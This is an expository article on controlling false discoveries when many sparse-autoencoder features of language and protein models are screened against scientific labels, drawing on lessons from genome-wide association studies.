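# False discoveries when screening thousands of model features for scientific hypotheses

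## What a feature screen is and why it produces false hits

A feature screen is a search through the internal activity of a trained machine-learning model for components that track something of scientific interest, such as a disease, the function of a protein or the effect of a treatment. Researchers first split the model's activity into features. Each feature is one direction or unit in that activity and has a numerical activation on each input, which is high on some proteins or documents and at or near zero on most. The features extracted from one place in a model make up a feature dictionary, which usually has thousands to hundreds of thousands of entries. Researchers then test every feature against a label, an outcome or a treatment, and any feature that passes the chosen threshold is a hit.

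Researchers who test only the concepts they already have in mind will miss whatever they did not think to measure. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (Carlson, 2025) gives this as one reason to test a whole dictionary of features at once. But each test has a small chance of a false positive, and a screen runs thousands of tests, so some features will pass by luck even when no feature in the dictionary is related to the label. Geneticists had the same problem when they searched the genome for variants linked to disease.

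### How a sparse autoencoder builds the dictionary

A model's neurons, the units that each output a single number, make poor features because one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. Many current screens therefore use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that represents the model's activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary.

Simon and Zou (2024), in *InterPLM*, built such dictionaries for ESM-2, a language model that learned from protein sequences instead of text. For each amino acid in a protein, each layer of the version they used puts out 320 numbers, which form a vector x. The SAE turns x into 10,240 activations f₁(x), f₂(x) and so on, nearly all of them zero, and rebuilds an approximation of x from them:

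x ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Here dᵢ is the direction that belongs to feature i and b is a fixed offset. Training has to find directions that rebuild x well while using few of them at a time. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, writes the usual objective, averaged over many inputs, as

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ |fᵢ(x)|

where x̂ is the rebuilt vector. The first term grows when the reconstruction is poor and the second grows with the total activation, so a larger λ gives a sparser dictionary. A quota can do the same job as the penalty: the SAEs in *RumiFold* (2026), a project that teaches a language model to fold proteins, keep 64 of their 16,384 features active at a time.

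Nothing in this training refers to biology, so the features have no names at first. Simon and Zou named them by screening. They compared every feature with each of 433 concepts, such as binding sites and structural motifs, from Swiss-Prot, a curated protein database. They scored each pair by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Precision is the share of the amino acids activating a feature that carry the annotation. Recall, as they computed it, is the share of annotated regions where the feature activates at least once. A feature counted as matching a concept if F1 exceeded 0.5 in each of two separate sets of 25,000 proteins. In the best layer, 2,548 features matched at least one concept, compared with at most 46 neurons.

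That comparison covers about 4.4 million feature–concept pairs per layer, and an F1 cut-off alone doesn't show how many would pass by chance. To check this, Simon and Zou shuffled the weights of ESM-2, trained new SAEs on the scrambled model and repeated the comparison. No feature matched a biological concept, though hundreds tracked single types of amino acid. This is good evidence that luck explains few of their matches, but they had tens of thousands of annotated proteins. A researcher screening features against a disease label in a few hundred patients has far less data, and needs a test that estimates how often chance alone would produce a match at least as strong as the one observed.

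### Testing one feature

Carlson's paper gives a simple example of such a test. In a survey experiment by a group of economists, some households read an expert account attributing inflation to pent-up demand, while a control group did not. The next day, participants explained inflation in their own words. Carlson ran each answer through a language model with a ready-made SAE attached and recorded whether each feature was active anywhere in the answer. Dropping the features that never fired left a table of 758 answers by 5,420 features. For each feature, Carlson tested whether reading the expert account changed how often that feature appeared.

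The null hypothesis for a feature is the statement that it has no relation of the tested kind to the label: in Carlson's case, that the effect of the treatment on the feature's appearance is zero. The researcher estimates the effect and divides it by its standard error, the typical size of the random error in the estimate. The result is a test statistic z. The p-value is the probability of a statistic at least as far from zero as this one if the null hypothesis is true:

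p = Pr(|Z| ≥ |z|), where Z follows the standard normal distribution

This version is two-sided because a large effect in either direction counts. When the null hypothesis is true, a valid p-value falls below any threshold α with probability α, so at a threshold of 0.05, one null feature in twenty becomes a hit on average. Power is the probability that a real effect of a given size becomes a hit. It is written 1 − β, where β is the probability of missing the effect.

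Rejecting a null hypothesis is evidence only about the relation that was tested. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that data on how features vary with a language model's output do not in general determine how the output will change when someone alters a feature. In an example they picked after their main analyses, a model completes the phrase "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Switching off the feature that their screen ranked first barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while switching off the 23rd-ranked feature raised it from 0.349 to 0.403. For the error rates below, a false hit is a feature that lacks the tested relation, so a true hit can still be useless for changing the model's output.

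### Error rates for a whole screen

With thousands of tests, the researcher needs an error rate for the whole set. The family of tests is all the tests that rate covers, including those that someone ran but did not report. The researcher knows R, the number of hits in the family, but not V, the number of those hits that are false.

The family-wise error rate (FWER) is the probability of at least one false hit:

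FWER = Pr(V ≥ 1)

The family-wise error rate (FWER), the probability of at least one false hit, rises quickly with the number of tests. For 100 independent tests of true null hypotheses at a threshold of 0.05, it is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. The crudest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable FWER by the number of tests. For 20,000 features and an acceptable FWER of 0.05, the threshold for each test is 2.5 × 10⁻⁶. A looser criterion, the k-FWER, is the probability of k or more false hits, Pr(V ≥ k). Carlson mostly uses k = 5, which tolerates up to four false hits.

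Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, proposed counting false hits as a proportion of the list. The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected share of false hits among all hits:

FDR = E[V / R], with V / R counted as zero when there are no hits

If no feature in the dictionary is real, every hit is false. The proportion of false hits is then 1 whenever the screen yields any hits, so the FDR equals the FWER. If some features are real, the FDR is smaller than the FWER, and a researcher who controls the FDR instead can use a more lenient threshold. The FDR is an average over hypothetical repetitions of the screen, so the proportion of false hits in any one list may be higher or lower than the stated rate.

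It also describes the list as a whole. A biologist about to spend a year on one feature wants to know about that feature, and for this there is the local false discovery rate: the probability that one particular hit is false, given its test statistic. It rests on what the statistician Bradley Efron calls the two-groups model. A share π₀ of the features are null, and their statistics follow a density f₀; the others follow a different density f₁. Bayes' theorem then gives

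local FDR(z) = π₀ f₀(z) / [π₀ f₀(z) + (1 − π₀) f₁(z)]

Efron (2008), in *Rejoinder*, endorses a suggestion he credits to Cai (2008), in *Comment*, to use the ordinary FDR to choose which candidates to report and the local FDR to judge how certain each one is. But nobody knows π₀ or f₁ in advance, and *MultipleTesting.com*, a guide to multiple-testing corrections for life scientists, warns that they are hard to estimate precisely.

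### A worked screen of 20,000 features

An invented example, used again in later sections, illustrates these quantities. A dictionary holds 20,000 features, of which 100 are truly related to the label, half positively and half negatively. Each of the 100 has a signal of 4.13 standard errors. The other 19,900 are unrelated to the label. The tests are independent and two-sided.

A null feature passes a threshold α with probability α, so the expected number of false hits is 19,900 × α. For a real feature, the z statistic has a mean of 4.13 (or −4.13) and a standard deviation of 1. If the threshold corresponds to a cut-off c on |z|, the probability that a real feature passes, called the power, is Φ(4.13 − c), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This ignores the negligible chance of passing in the wrong direction. At α = 0.001 the cut-off is 3.29 and the power is Φ(0.84), or 80%.

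| Threshold | Power | Expected true hits | Expected false hits | Share of hits that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p < 0.05 | 98% | 98 | 995 | 9% |
| p < 0.01 | 94% | 94 | 199 | 32% |
| p < 0.001 | 80% | 80 | 20 | 80% |
| p < 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ (Bonferroni) | 28% | 28 | 0.05 | over 99% |

At the conventional significance threshold of 0.05, the researcher would get about 1,093 hits, of which ten in eleven would be false. Carlson does a similar calculation for 10,000 features, 100 of them real, and assumes that the screen catches every real one. This gives 595 hits, 83% of them false. Doubling the size of the dictionary without adding real features doubles the number of false hits and adds no true ones, so a larger dictionary is not necessarily an improvement.

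Tightening the threshold from 0.05 to 0.001 is well worth it, since it removes about 975 false hits and loses only 18 true ones. Tightening it further to the Bonferroni cut is more doubtful, because that removes the remaining 20 false hits but loses another 52 true ones. A real feature whose statistic equals its expected value of 4.13 has a p-value of about 4 × 10⁻⁵, which is impressive by any ordinary standard but still fails the Bonferroni cut.

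The 80% in the third row is an average over hits that differ widely in how likely they are to be false. Under the two-groups formula, a feature that just passes p < 0.001 (z = 3.29) has a 72% probability of being false. At z = 4 the probability is 12%, and at z = 5 it is about 0.2%. So the weakest hits can be mostly false even when the list as a whole has an acceptable false discovery rate.

The example is simpler than a real screen in at least one respect. Features in a real dictionary overlap, and Carlson expects their test statistics to depend on one another in complicated ways. Dependence doesn't change the expected counts in the table, but it can make the number of false hits in a single screen differ much more from the expected count. With independent tests, the third row would typically give 20 false hits, plus or minus four or five.

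### The share of hits that are true

The last column of the table follows from a formula that became well known through Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*. Let R* be the ratio of real to null relationships among those tested (the star distinguishes it from the number of hits). Then

share of hits that are true = (1 − β) R* / [(1 − β) R* + α]

Ioannidis calls this share the positive predictive value. If π is the prior share of features that are real, it equals π(1 − β) / [π(1 − β) + (1 − π)α]. In the worked example, R* is 100/19,900, or about 0.005. At p < 0.001, (1 − β)R* is 0.80 × 0.005 = 0.004, so the share is 0.004 / (0.004 + 0.001), or 80%. A hit is more likely true than false when (1 − β)R* exceeds α, which in this screen happens at thresholds below roughly 0.0045.

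The formula is very sensitive to the prior share, the one quantity the researcher does not know. If only 10 of the 20,000 features are real and everything else stays the same, the number of false hits hardly changes, but the number of true hits falls to a tenth. The share of hits that are true drops from 9% to 1% at p < 0.05, from 32% to 4% at p < 0.01, and from 80% to 29% at p < 0.001. Only the Bonferroni list keeps a high share, at 98%, and it now holds fewer than three features on average. The share is even lower in Ioannidis's own example, where ten of 100,000 genetic variants are related to schizophrenia. With 60% power and a threshold of 0.05, only 0.12% of the hits are true.

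The prior share can also be much higher. Enkhbayar tested 512 features of a small language model against the sentiment of film reviews and selected 129 at a target FDR of 10%. If a quarter of the tested features really are related to the label, and power is as in the worked example, even a threshold of p < 0.05 gives a list in which about 87% of the features are true hits. But those 512 were the most active of 32,768 features, and sentiment is easy to find in film reviews, so a quarter would be a poor prior for a search for an unknown marker of a rare disease.

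Ioannidis adds a term for bias, u, the proportion of analyses that should have been negative but are reported as findings because of flexible definitions or selective reporting. In the worked example at p < 0.001, a u of 1% adds about 199 false hits, and the share of hits that are true falls from 80% to 27%. A strict threshold does not prevent these false hits. Trying several versions of the label and keeping whichever hits appear could easily add as many.

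Goodman and Greenland (2007) criticized the paper in an article also titled *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*. They agreed that false claims are more common than many suspect, but argued that the proof is partly circular because its model allows no study to supply more than modest evidence against a null hypothesis. Ioannidis (2007), in a reply with the same title, answered that the equations accept any threshold. That answer seems good enough for feature screens, since the researcher chooses the threshold and the table shows how much the choice matters. Another difficulty is the assumption that each hypothesis is simply true or false, which *Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?* treats as fundamental to the model. Many features may have some tiny relation to a label, in which case the useful question is whether the relation is large enough to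 matter.

### Candidate lists and established claims

The best row of the table depends on how the researcher will use the hits. Hypothesis generation produces a list of candidates for further testing, without a claim that each is true. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) describes a pipeline of this sort, in which a statistical model picks the features that best predict an outcome and a language model then writes each one up as a hypothesis. For such a list, an FDR of 20% may be sensible. The p < 0.001 row offers 80 real features along with 20 false ones, which is acceptable if following up on a false hit takes little enough effort. A claim that a particular feature tracks a disease needs a low FWER or a low local false discovery rate, because readers will rely on that one feature rather than on the list as a whole.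 It also needs confirmation, which means testing a hypothesis fixed in advance on data or experiments that played no part in choosing it. Genetics shows why confirmation matters. *Most Published Research Findings Are False* (Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens, 2007) cites a survey of reported links between gene variants and common diseases, in which six of the 166 links studied three or more times replicated consistently.

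## What genome-wide association studies teach about large screens

For years, most of the links that human geneticists published between genes and common diseases failed to replicate. They then changed how they searched, and within a few years most of their new findings replicated. Much of what they learned applies to feature screens, but genetic variants have some convenient properties that features lack.

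### Candidate genes

A genetic variant is a place in the genome where people's DNA differs. In the 1990s measuring one was slow and expensive, so researchers tested a few variants in genes with a plausible biological role, called candidate genes. For depression, the favourite was a variant in the serotonin transporter gene, because many researchers thought serotonin was central to the illness. According to *The Genetics of Major Depression*, researchers had tested almost 200 genes for a link with depression by 2013, and few groups agreed on the results.

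The survey that found only six of 166 links replicated consistently used a strict standard. *Genetics in psychiatry* explains that a link met it only if at least 75% of the follow-up studies were positive, and that well over half of the other 160 links were found again at least once. When researchers later pooled 301 studies of 25 links, the evidence supported eight, mostly with small effects. So perhaps a third of the original reports were right, but nobody could tell which ones from the reports alone.

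Low power explains much of this. The strongest single variant in a genome-wide study of depression with about 480,000 people multiplies the odds of the illness by only 1.044. Detecting it with 80% power at p < 0.05 takes roughly 34,100 people, but the median sample in 103 studies of how candidate genes interact with the environment was 345. A study of that size would detect that variant about 6% of the time, and a variant with no effect would pass the same threshold 5% of the time, so a significant result is almost no evidence of a real effect. Selective publication added to the problem. In those studies, 96% of the novel findings were significant, compared with 27% of the attempts to replicate them.

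In 2019 a team of geneticists ran a much better test of the 18 most studied depression genes. They registered their analysis plan in advance and used samples of 62,138 to 443,264 people, depending on the measure of depression. For 16 of the genes, they tested the most studied variant against up to eight of these measures, with a significance threshold of 0.05/16, or about 0.003. Out of roughly 120 tests, one passed, and its effect on the severity score was less than 2%. Chance alone would produce about 0.4 passes on average. None of the interactions with trauma or poverty passed. As a set, the 18 genes were no more strongly associated with depression than other genes were. DRD2 passed a gene-level test in one sample but not in the other.

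Defenders of candidate genes had argued that large studies measure depression too crudely. The team tested this objection by simulation. Even if half the diagnoses and half the reports of trauma had been set by coin toss, the study would almost certainly have detected effects large enough to detect in a study of 1,000 people.

The candidate genes were reasonable guesses given what psychiatrists knew in the 1990s, but their plausible mechanisms gave little protection against false hits. This should worry anyone who validates features by reading the inputs that activate them most and keeping the features that make sense. Enkhbayar points out that none of the usual validation methods (manual reading, automated scoring of explanations, interventions on the model and correlation with labels) controls the share of false discoveries.

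### Screening the whole genome

A genome-wide association study (GWAS) measures hundreds of thousands of variants in people with and without a disease, and tests whether each variant's frequency differs between the two groups. Neil Risch and Kathleen Merikangas proposed the approach in 1996, but it became practical only with cheap genotyping arrays, chips that read all these variants at once. *Child Development and Molecular Genetics* describes an early success from 2005, in which a study with only 96 cases and 50 controls found a variant with a large effect on age-related macular degeneration, an eye disease. Most effects turned out to be far smaller. In 2007, the Wellcome Trust Case Control Consortium, a British project, published results from 2,000 patients for each of seven diseases and 3,000 shared controls. *Optimizing the Power of Genome-Wide Association Studies* reports that most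 of its new associations have since been replicated in other samples. In *How to Interpret a Genome-wide Association Study*, Pearson and Manolio (2008) counted nearly 100 regions of the genome with replicated associations, for as many as 40 diseases.

With the new method, researchers used a threshold that accounted for a search of the whole genome, however few variants they found interesting, and journals came to expect replication. In June 2007 a working group of two American research institutes published criteria for what should count as replication. *Is Replication the Gold Standard for Validating Genome-Wide Association Findings?* reports that reviewers commonly judge a genome-wide study by whether replication evidence accompanies it, but argues that even well-designed studies will often fail to replicate true findings because the effects are so small. The 2019 depression team saw this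 when they looked up the 16 strongest hits from an earlier genome-wide study in an independent sample. Three passed, which was within the range of two to seven they had expected given a median power of 14%.

### Where the threshold of 5 × 10⁻⁸ comes from

The usual threshold for a genome-wide study is a Bonferroni correction for a million tests:

0.05 / 1,000,000 = 5 × 10⁻⁸

Risch and Merikangas derived the genome-wide significance threshold of 5 × 10⁻⁸ by assuming 100,000 genes with five variants each and a one-sided test for each of the two versions of every variant. Humans have far fewer genes than that, so the original reasoning is obsolete, but later estimates gave nearly the same threshold.

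Those estimates had to allow for correlations between neighbouring variants. Two variants that nearly always occur together amount to about one test. Geneticists look for the effective number of tests, which is the number of independent tests that would need the same threshold. *Estimation of the multiple testing burden for genomewide association studies* (2008) puts it at about a million for Europeans and twice that for Africans, whose genomes have weaker correlations between neighbours. Dividing 0.05 by two million gives a threshold of 2.5 × 10⁻⁸, so the right threshold depends on the population even in genetics.

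Dudbridge and Gusnanto (2008), in *Estimation of significance thresholds for genomewide association scans*, estimated the number of independent tests from data. They took 2,989 British people from two control groups, labelled a random half of them "cases" and tested about 359,000 variants. Since the labels were random, every hit was false. They repeated this 10,000 times and recorded the smallest p-value each time. It fell below 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ in 5% of the repetitions, so a researcher who uses that threshold on those variants has a 5% family-wise error rate. The threshold corresponds to about 228,000 independent tests, or 63% of the number they ran.

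But Dudbridge and Gusnanto's variants were only a sample of those in the genome. They thinned the data to see how the effective number of tests grew as they added variants, then extrapolated the curve to an infinitely dense set. This gave about 693,000 tests and a threshold of 7.2 × 10⁻⁸. They also tried a shortcut that computes the effective number from the correlations between variants, without any shuffling. It gave 33,000, compared with 228,000 from shuffling, so it would have made the threshold far too lenient.

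Dudbridge and Gusnanto had a good reason for extrapolating. If a researcher picks one variant at random, tests it and gets p = 0.05, correcting for the number of tests changes nothing, because there was only one. But announcing a discovery would be absurd, because a random variant is very unlikely to matter. They conclude that the threshold should reflect the size of the whole genome, regardless of which variants a chip includes.

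The Wellcome Trust consortium made the role of prior odds explicit. It assumed a million independent regions, ten of them related to the disease, and 50% power. In odds form, Ioannidis's formula is the prior odds times power divided by α, so odds of 10 to 1 require

(10 / 1,000,000) × 0.5 / α = 10, which gives α = 5 × 10⁻⁷

When Dudbridge and Gusnanto wrote, 10 of the first 11 attempts to replicate the consortium's hits had succeeded, which fits the target well. If the hit that didn't replicate was false, the study had failed by the family-wise standard, but geneticists considered it a success.

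The same calculation applies to the hypothetical screen of 20,000 features, 100 of them real. Odds of 10 to 1 that a hit is real require a threshold of about 3.6 × 10⁻⁴, which gives roughly 71 true hits and seven false ones. This threshold is more than 100 times as lenient as the Bonferroni threshold of 2.5 × 10⁻⁶. A researcher who used the genetics threshold of 5 × 10⁻⁸ would be correcting for a million tests after running 20,000, and would miss nine in ten of the real features.

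### Correlated variants and loci

Long stretches of a chromosome stay together when it passes from parent to child, so a mutation is inherited with the variants around it for many generations. A chip can therefore cover most of the genome without measuring all of the 10 million or so common variants mentioned in *A HapMap harvest of insights into the genetics of common disease* by Manolio, Brooks and Collins. Among a million well-chosen variants, adjacent ones have correlations above 0.95.

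One causal variant therefore produces a cluster of hits. Geneticists group the cluster into a locus, a region of the genome, and count it as one finding. *Meta-Analysis of Genome-Wide Scans for Human Adult Stature Identifies Novel Loci* reports a scan of 12,611 adults for variants related to height. In that scan, 86 variants passed a preliminary threshold, but they came from only 35 regions. The researchers then chose 52 of the 86 to test in new people.

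A genome-wide association study identifies a locus, and fine-mapping tries to find which variant in it is responsible. Researchers measure the region more densely, compare how well each variant accounts for the signal, and often need experiments in cells or animals to identify the causal variant. The variant with the smallest p-value is not necessarily the causal one, since a neighbour that has a correlation of 0.95 with the causal variant can have a smaller p-value by chance.

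Clusters of hits also help catch measurement errors. The Wellcome Trust consortium followed up only regions where several variants showed evidence of association, since a lone hit among correlated neighbours is more likely to be an error.

Like genetic variants, features come in clusters. A researcher who finds 40 hits may have found only five distinct things, and should say so. If several features respond to the same concept, the top-ranked one is not necessarily the one that matters. But features have no positions on a chromosome, so the researcher has to define clusters by correlated activations or similar directions, and someone else could reasonably draw the boundaries differently.

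### False associations from ancestry

Correcting for the number of tests does not remove confounding. Suppose a variant has no effect on a disease, but its frequency is 60% in one population and 20% in another. Suppose 60% of the patients in a study and 40% of the controls come from the first population, perhaps because of where the clinics are, and the rest come from the second. The variant's frequency will then be 44% among patients and 36% among controls. With 2,000 people in each group, that difference is nearly seven standard errors, and about 5.5 is enough for a p-value of 5 × 10⁻⁸. The variant would be a hit, and it would replicate in any study that recruited people in the same way.

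Geneticists deal with this partly by comparing people within one ancestry group and adjusting for principal components, the combinations of variants that account for the largest genetic differences in the sample and so largely reflect ancestry. *A large meta-analysis identifies genes associated with anterior uveitis*, a study of an eye inflammation, did both, using 30 principal components, and also adjusted for age, sex and laboratory batch. Peters (2009), in *Reporting and evaluating genetic association studies*, treats ancestry, multiple testing and replication as basic considerations in any such study.

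The inputs to a feature screen also come in groups. Patients come from different hospitals that write notes differently, proteins belong to evolutionary families, and one author may have written many of the documents. If the label is more common in some groups than in others, any feature that responds to the group will appear to respond to the label. One such difference can affect thousands of features at once, which inflates test statistics across the whole dictionary.

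Adjusting for known groups carries over easily to model features, but adjusting for principal components is riskier. In genetics, removing the main patterns of variation rarely removes an effect of the disease, because a disease cannot change a person's genome. But it can change much of a scan or clinical note, so the main patterns in the features may be exactly what the researcher is looking for. It seems safer to record the hospital, batch and protein family and adjust for those directly.

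### Very large samples

Genome-wide studies of height have found more associations as their samples have grown. According to *Predicting Physical Appearance from DNA Data*, the first three studies had more than 50,000 samples between them and found 54 loci that explained about 5% of the variation in height. A later analysis of more than 180,000 samples found 180 loci. In 2022, *A saturated map of common genetic variants associated with human height* covered 5.4 million people and found 12,111 independent variants. *Estimating the Number of Polygenic Diseases Among Six Mutually Exclusive Entities* reports that these variants account for nearly all of the heritability that common variants can explain in Europeans. The map was only 10–20% complete for other ancestries.

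Most of these associations are probably real, but we learn less and less from them about how height works. Boyle, Li and Pritchard (2017), in *An expanded view of complex traits*, observed that the signals for complex traits are spread across most of the genome, including near many genes with no obvious connection to disease. They proposed that gene regulatory networks are so interconnected that any gene active in the relevant cells can slightly affect the few core genes that matter directly. Other geneticists have doubted that a small set of core genes exists, but they largely accept that the signals are this widespread. Pritchard (2018), in *Omnigenic architecture of human complex traits*, gave an unpublished estimate that about half of all common variants have some association with schizophrenia.

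If the same holds for features, many with negligible effects will become hits once the sample is large enough, because a test statistic grows with the square root of the sample size. In the invented screen, a feature with a tenth of the real features' effect has an expected statistic of 0.41 and almost never passes p < 0.001. With 100 times as many inputs, its expected statistic is 4.13 and it passes four times in five. Feature screens can reach this point quickly, since running another million documents through a model is much cheaper than recruiting another million patients. Entanglement, where one feature responds weakly to several concepts, would spread a single effect over many features in the same way.

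The sensible remedy is to decide how large a relation must be to be interesting and test against that threshold, or at least report effect sizes next to p-values. The F1 cut-off of 0.5 that Simon and Zou used for protein features works this way, because a feature that tracks a concept only weakly can't reach it however many proteins they add.

### How far features resemble variants

| | Genetic variants | Features | Substitute in a feature screen |
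|---|---|---|---|
| The list | The same for everyone, in public catalogues | Depends on the model, layer, dictionary size and training seed | Fix and publish the dictionary before the screen |
| Size of the search | About a million independent common variants in Europeans | Whatever the researcher chooses | Estimate a threshold for the dictionary in use |
| Order in time | Set before the disease | Often computed from data recorded after it | Use earlier data, or randomize the treatment |
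| Neighbours | Position on a chromosome | No position | Group features by correlation or direction |
| Replication | The same variant in new people | The same feature only with the same dictionary | Apply the unchanged dictionary to new data |

The most serious difference is that the list of features is unstable. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same model and data and changed only the random seed that sets the starting weights. For a dictionary of 131,000 features from one part of the language model Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared across seeds. They concluded that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up a model's activity but should not be treated as a complete list of the features the model really uses. If two laboratories each trained their own dictionary and one found 100 hits,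 the other might have counterparts for only about 30 of them, even if every hit were real.

That estimate may be too pessimistic because it assumes that hits are as unstable as other features. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimated for each feature the probability that a similar one reappears in a separately trained SAE. Stable features carried most of the information needed to reconstruct the model's activity and preserve its predictions. Unstable features mattered little individually and mostly responded to rare, superficial patterns in the text. But a marker of a rare disease is also likely to activate rarely, so it could be among the unstable features.

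Gerasimov and colleagues also found that unstable features are not simply noise, because several of them together can cover the same small subspace of the model's activity in every training run, even though their individual directions differ. This suggests treating a subspace roughly as geneticists treat a locus. A researcher who can't find a matching feature in a second dictionary could test whether the corresponding group of features is related to the label.

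No single threshold can serve all feature screens, because the search has no natural size. Geneticists can correct for the whole genome because there is only one. A dictionary can have 16,000 features or 131,000, and nothing in the model settles which is right. The procedure of Dudbridge and Gusnanto still works for any particular dictionary. The researcher shuffles the labels, reruns the whole screen, records the smallest p-value and repeats. Geneticists already do something similar when the standard threshold doesn't fit. *Whole-genome sequence-based association analysis of African American individuals*, a study of bipolar disorder and schizophrenia, used 5,000 permutations to estimate the effective number of tests in each comparison. It added these up across comparisons, to about 16.2 million, and set a stricter threshold of 3.1 × 10⁻⁹. Someone who screens four layers of a model should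 likewise count the tests in all four.

A permutation test cannot detect every way the features depend on the data. A person's genotype is fixed at conception, so an illness can't cause it. But a feature computed from a patient's notes may respond to the name of an antidepressant, and will then correlate strongly with depression without helping to explain what causes it. Randomizing a treatment solves this problem, because the researcher knows that the treatment came first and that nothing about the participants influenced who got it.

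Circularity is harder to spot. Fine-tuning the model on the disease labels of the patients in the screen may produce features that fit only those patients' labels. Shuffling the labels afterwards will not expose this. The features fit the original labels but not the shuffled ones, so the false hits will look highly significant. An SAE trained on the same patients without their labels is less of a worry, though its features may describe those patients better than new patients. Carlson avoided both problems by using a ready-made SAE on a model that had not been trained for the task.

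The nearest substitute for the catalogue of variants is a dictionary published before the screen. The researcher releases the SAE's weights, specifies the exact model version and layer, and states which label they will test. This stops them from trying several dictionaries and reporting the one with the best hits, and it lets others test the same features on new data. However, a frozen dictionary may lack the feature that matters, just as early genotyping chips missed rare variants, and models, unlike the genome, go out of use.

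A public dictionary would also make results easier to combine. The 2019 depression team could not access much of the psychiatric consortium's raw genetic data, so they used its published summary results for each variant. They could do this only because a variant's label means the same thing in every laboratory. With a public dictionary, researchers could similarly reuse a table of effect sizes and p-values for all 20,000 features, including those that missed the threshold.

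## Stating the hypothesis and counting the tests

To interpret a feature's p-value, a reader has to know which null hypothesis it tests and how many other tests the researcher ran before settling on the ones in the paper.

### Four null hypotheses

Suppose a researcher runs hospital notes through a language model and looks for features that track heart failure. One feature, which fires on mentions of swollen ankles, passes the screen. Calling this feature real could mean any of four things.

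The weakest claim is that the feature fires more often in the notes of patients with heart failure. Comparing patients with and without heart failure tests the null hypothesis that the feature and the label are unrelated in the population the patients were sampled from. The test guards against mistaking a chance difference in the sample for a pattern.

A stronger claim is that the swollen-ankle feature carries information about heart failure that the other features lack. Suppose a second feature fires on diuretics, the drugs doctors prescribe for swelling. If notes that mention swollen ankles are linked to heart failure only because they tend to mention diuretics too, the ankle feature is associated with the label but adds nothing to the diuretic feature. Among notes that mention diuretics, and among notes that don't, it fires equally often in patients with and without heart failure. The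 knockoff method that Enkhbayar applied to film reviews tests this second null hypothesis, that a feature adds nothing to the others. If the dictionary holds two identical ankle features, neither adds anything to the other, so the null hypothesis is true of both and a perfect test would report neither.

The researcher might instead mean that the model uses the feature. The null hypothesis is then that changing the feature does not change the model's output. To test it, the researcher switches the feature off (ablation) or adds more of its direction to the model's activity (steering), and checks whether the predicted probability of heart failure changes. This is a claim about the model, which may be wrong about medicine. Some screens don't need this test. Carlson used a model to measure what households wrote about inflation, and for that purpose it doesn't matter whether a feature would change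 the model's next word.

Finally, the researcher might mean that the relation holds outside the dataset. If a hospital's heart clinic fills in a form with a question about ankles and its other clinics don't, the association would persist however many more notes were collected from that hospital. It would not appear in notes from other hospitals, so testing this claim requires data from elsewhere.

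| Null hypothesis | Error the test controls | What a rejection leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No association with the label | Taking a chance difference for a pattern | Whether another feature or a difference between clinics explains it |
| No association given the other features | Crediting a feature that only echoes others in the dictionary | Concepts the dictionary lacks; whether the model uses the feature |
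| No effect on the model's output | Taking a bystander for something the output depends on | Other prompts and other sizes of change; whether the model is right |
| No relation beyond the dataset | Taking a quirk of one source for a general fact | Places unlike those the new data came from; what causes what |

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make a similar separation using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causal questions. The lowest rung covers associations, the next covers the effects of interventions, and the top covers what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Evidence from one rung does not support a claim on the next. If activity in a layer predicts whether a chatbot will refuse a request, a researcher may say that refusal can be read from that layer, but not that the layer computes it. If editing the activity changes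 how often the chatbot refuses, the result holds for the prompts tested but may fail on a new kind of jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around the refusal. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) lists this mismatch between evidence and claim as one of four ways interpretability studies fail, alongside sampling error, explanations that fit badly and explanations that fit no better than their rivals. A correction for multiple testing deals with only part of the sampling error.

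### Why activations cannot settle what an intervention will do

Interventions take more work than correlations, so it would be convenient if a strong association implied an effect on the output. Guo and colleagues prove that in general it doesn't, and their smallest example needs only two prompts. Call the model's activity on them x₁ and x₂, and let F(x) be the output. Pick a direction v perpendicular to x₁ − x₂, and for any number t define

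F_t(x) = F(x) + t v·(x − x₁)

Every F_t gives the same outputs as F on both prompts, because the added term is zero at x₁ and x₂. But a push of one unit along v changes the output by t more under F_t than under F. The two observations therefore fit an effect of any size or sign. A correlation, p-value or fitted slope computed from them is the same under every F_t, so none of these statistics can identify the true effect.

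In their experiments, Guo and colleagues compared only prompts with the same task, answer and length, at most eleven at a time. Over 99.9% of a typical steering edit, measured by length, lay outside the directions those prompts had explored. Thousands of varied documents would explore more directions, so the theorem might rule out much less.

But overlapping features remain a problem however many prompts are used. Suppose two features always have equal activations, but the model reads only the second feature. A line fitted to the first feature predicts that raising it by one unit raises the output by one unit, but raising it has no effect. The first null hypothesis is then false for both features, the second is true for both, and the third is false only for the feature the model reads.

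Guo and colleagues then measured the gap in four pairs of a language model and a ready-made SAE, on eleven tasks that included naming capitals, giving antonyms and adding numbers. For each task, they selected features with an importance test that allows for dependence between features, at a false discovery rate of 5%. They switched off each selected feature individually on held-out prompts and recorded the change in the probability of the correct answer. They compared this change with two predictions. The first multiplied the gradient, the rate at which the output changes with the feature's activity, by the change in activity. The second used a probe, a line fitted to the feature's activity and the output across prompts.

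| Model | Features in the dictionary | Gradient predicts the right sign | Probe predicts the right sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 24,576 | 92% | 21% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 16,384 | 91% | 22% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 131,072 | 93% | 17% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32,768 | 97% | 35% |

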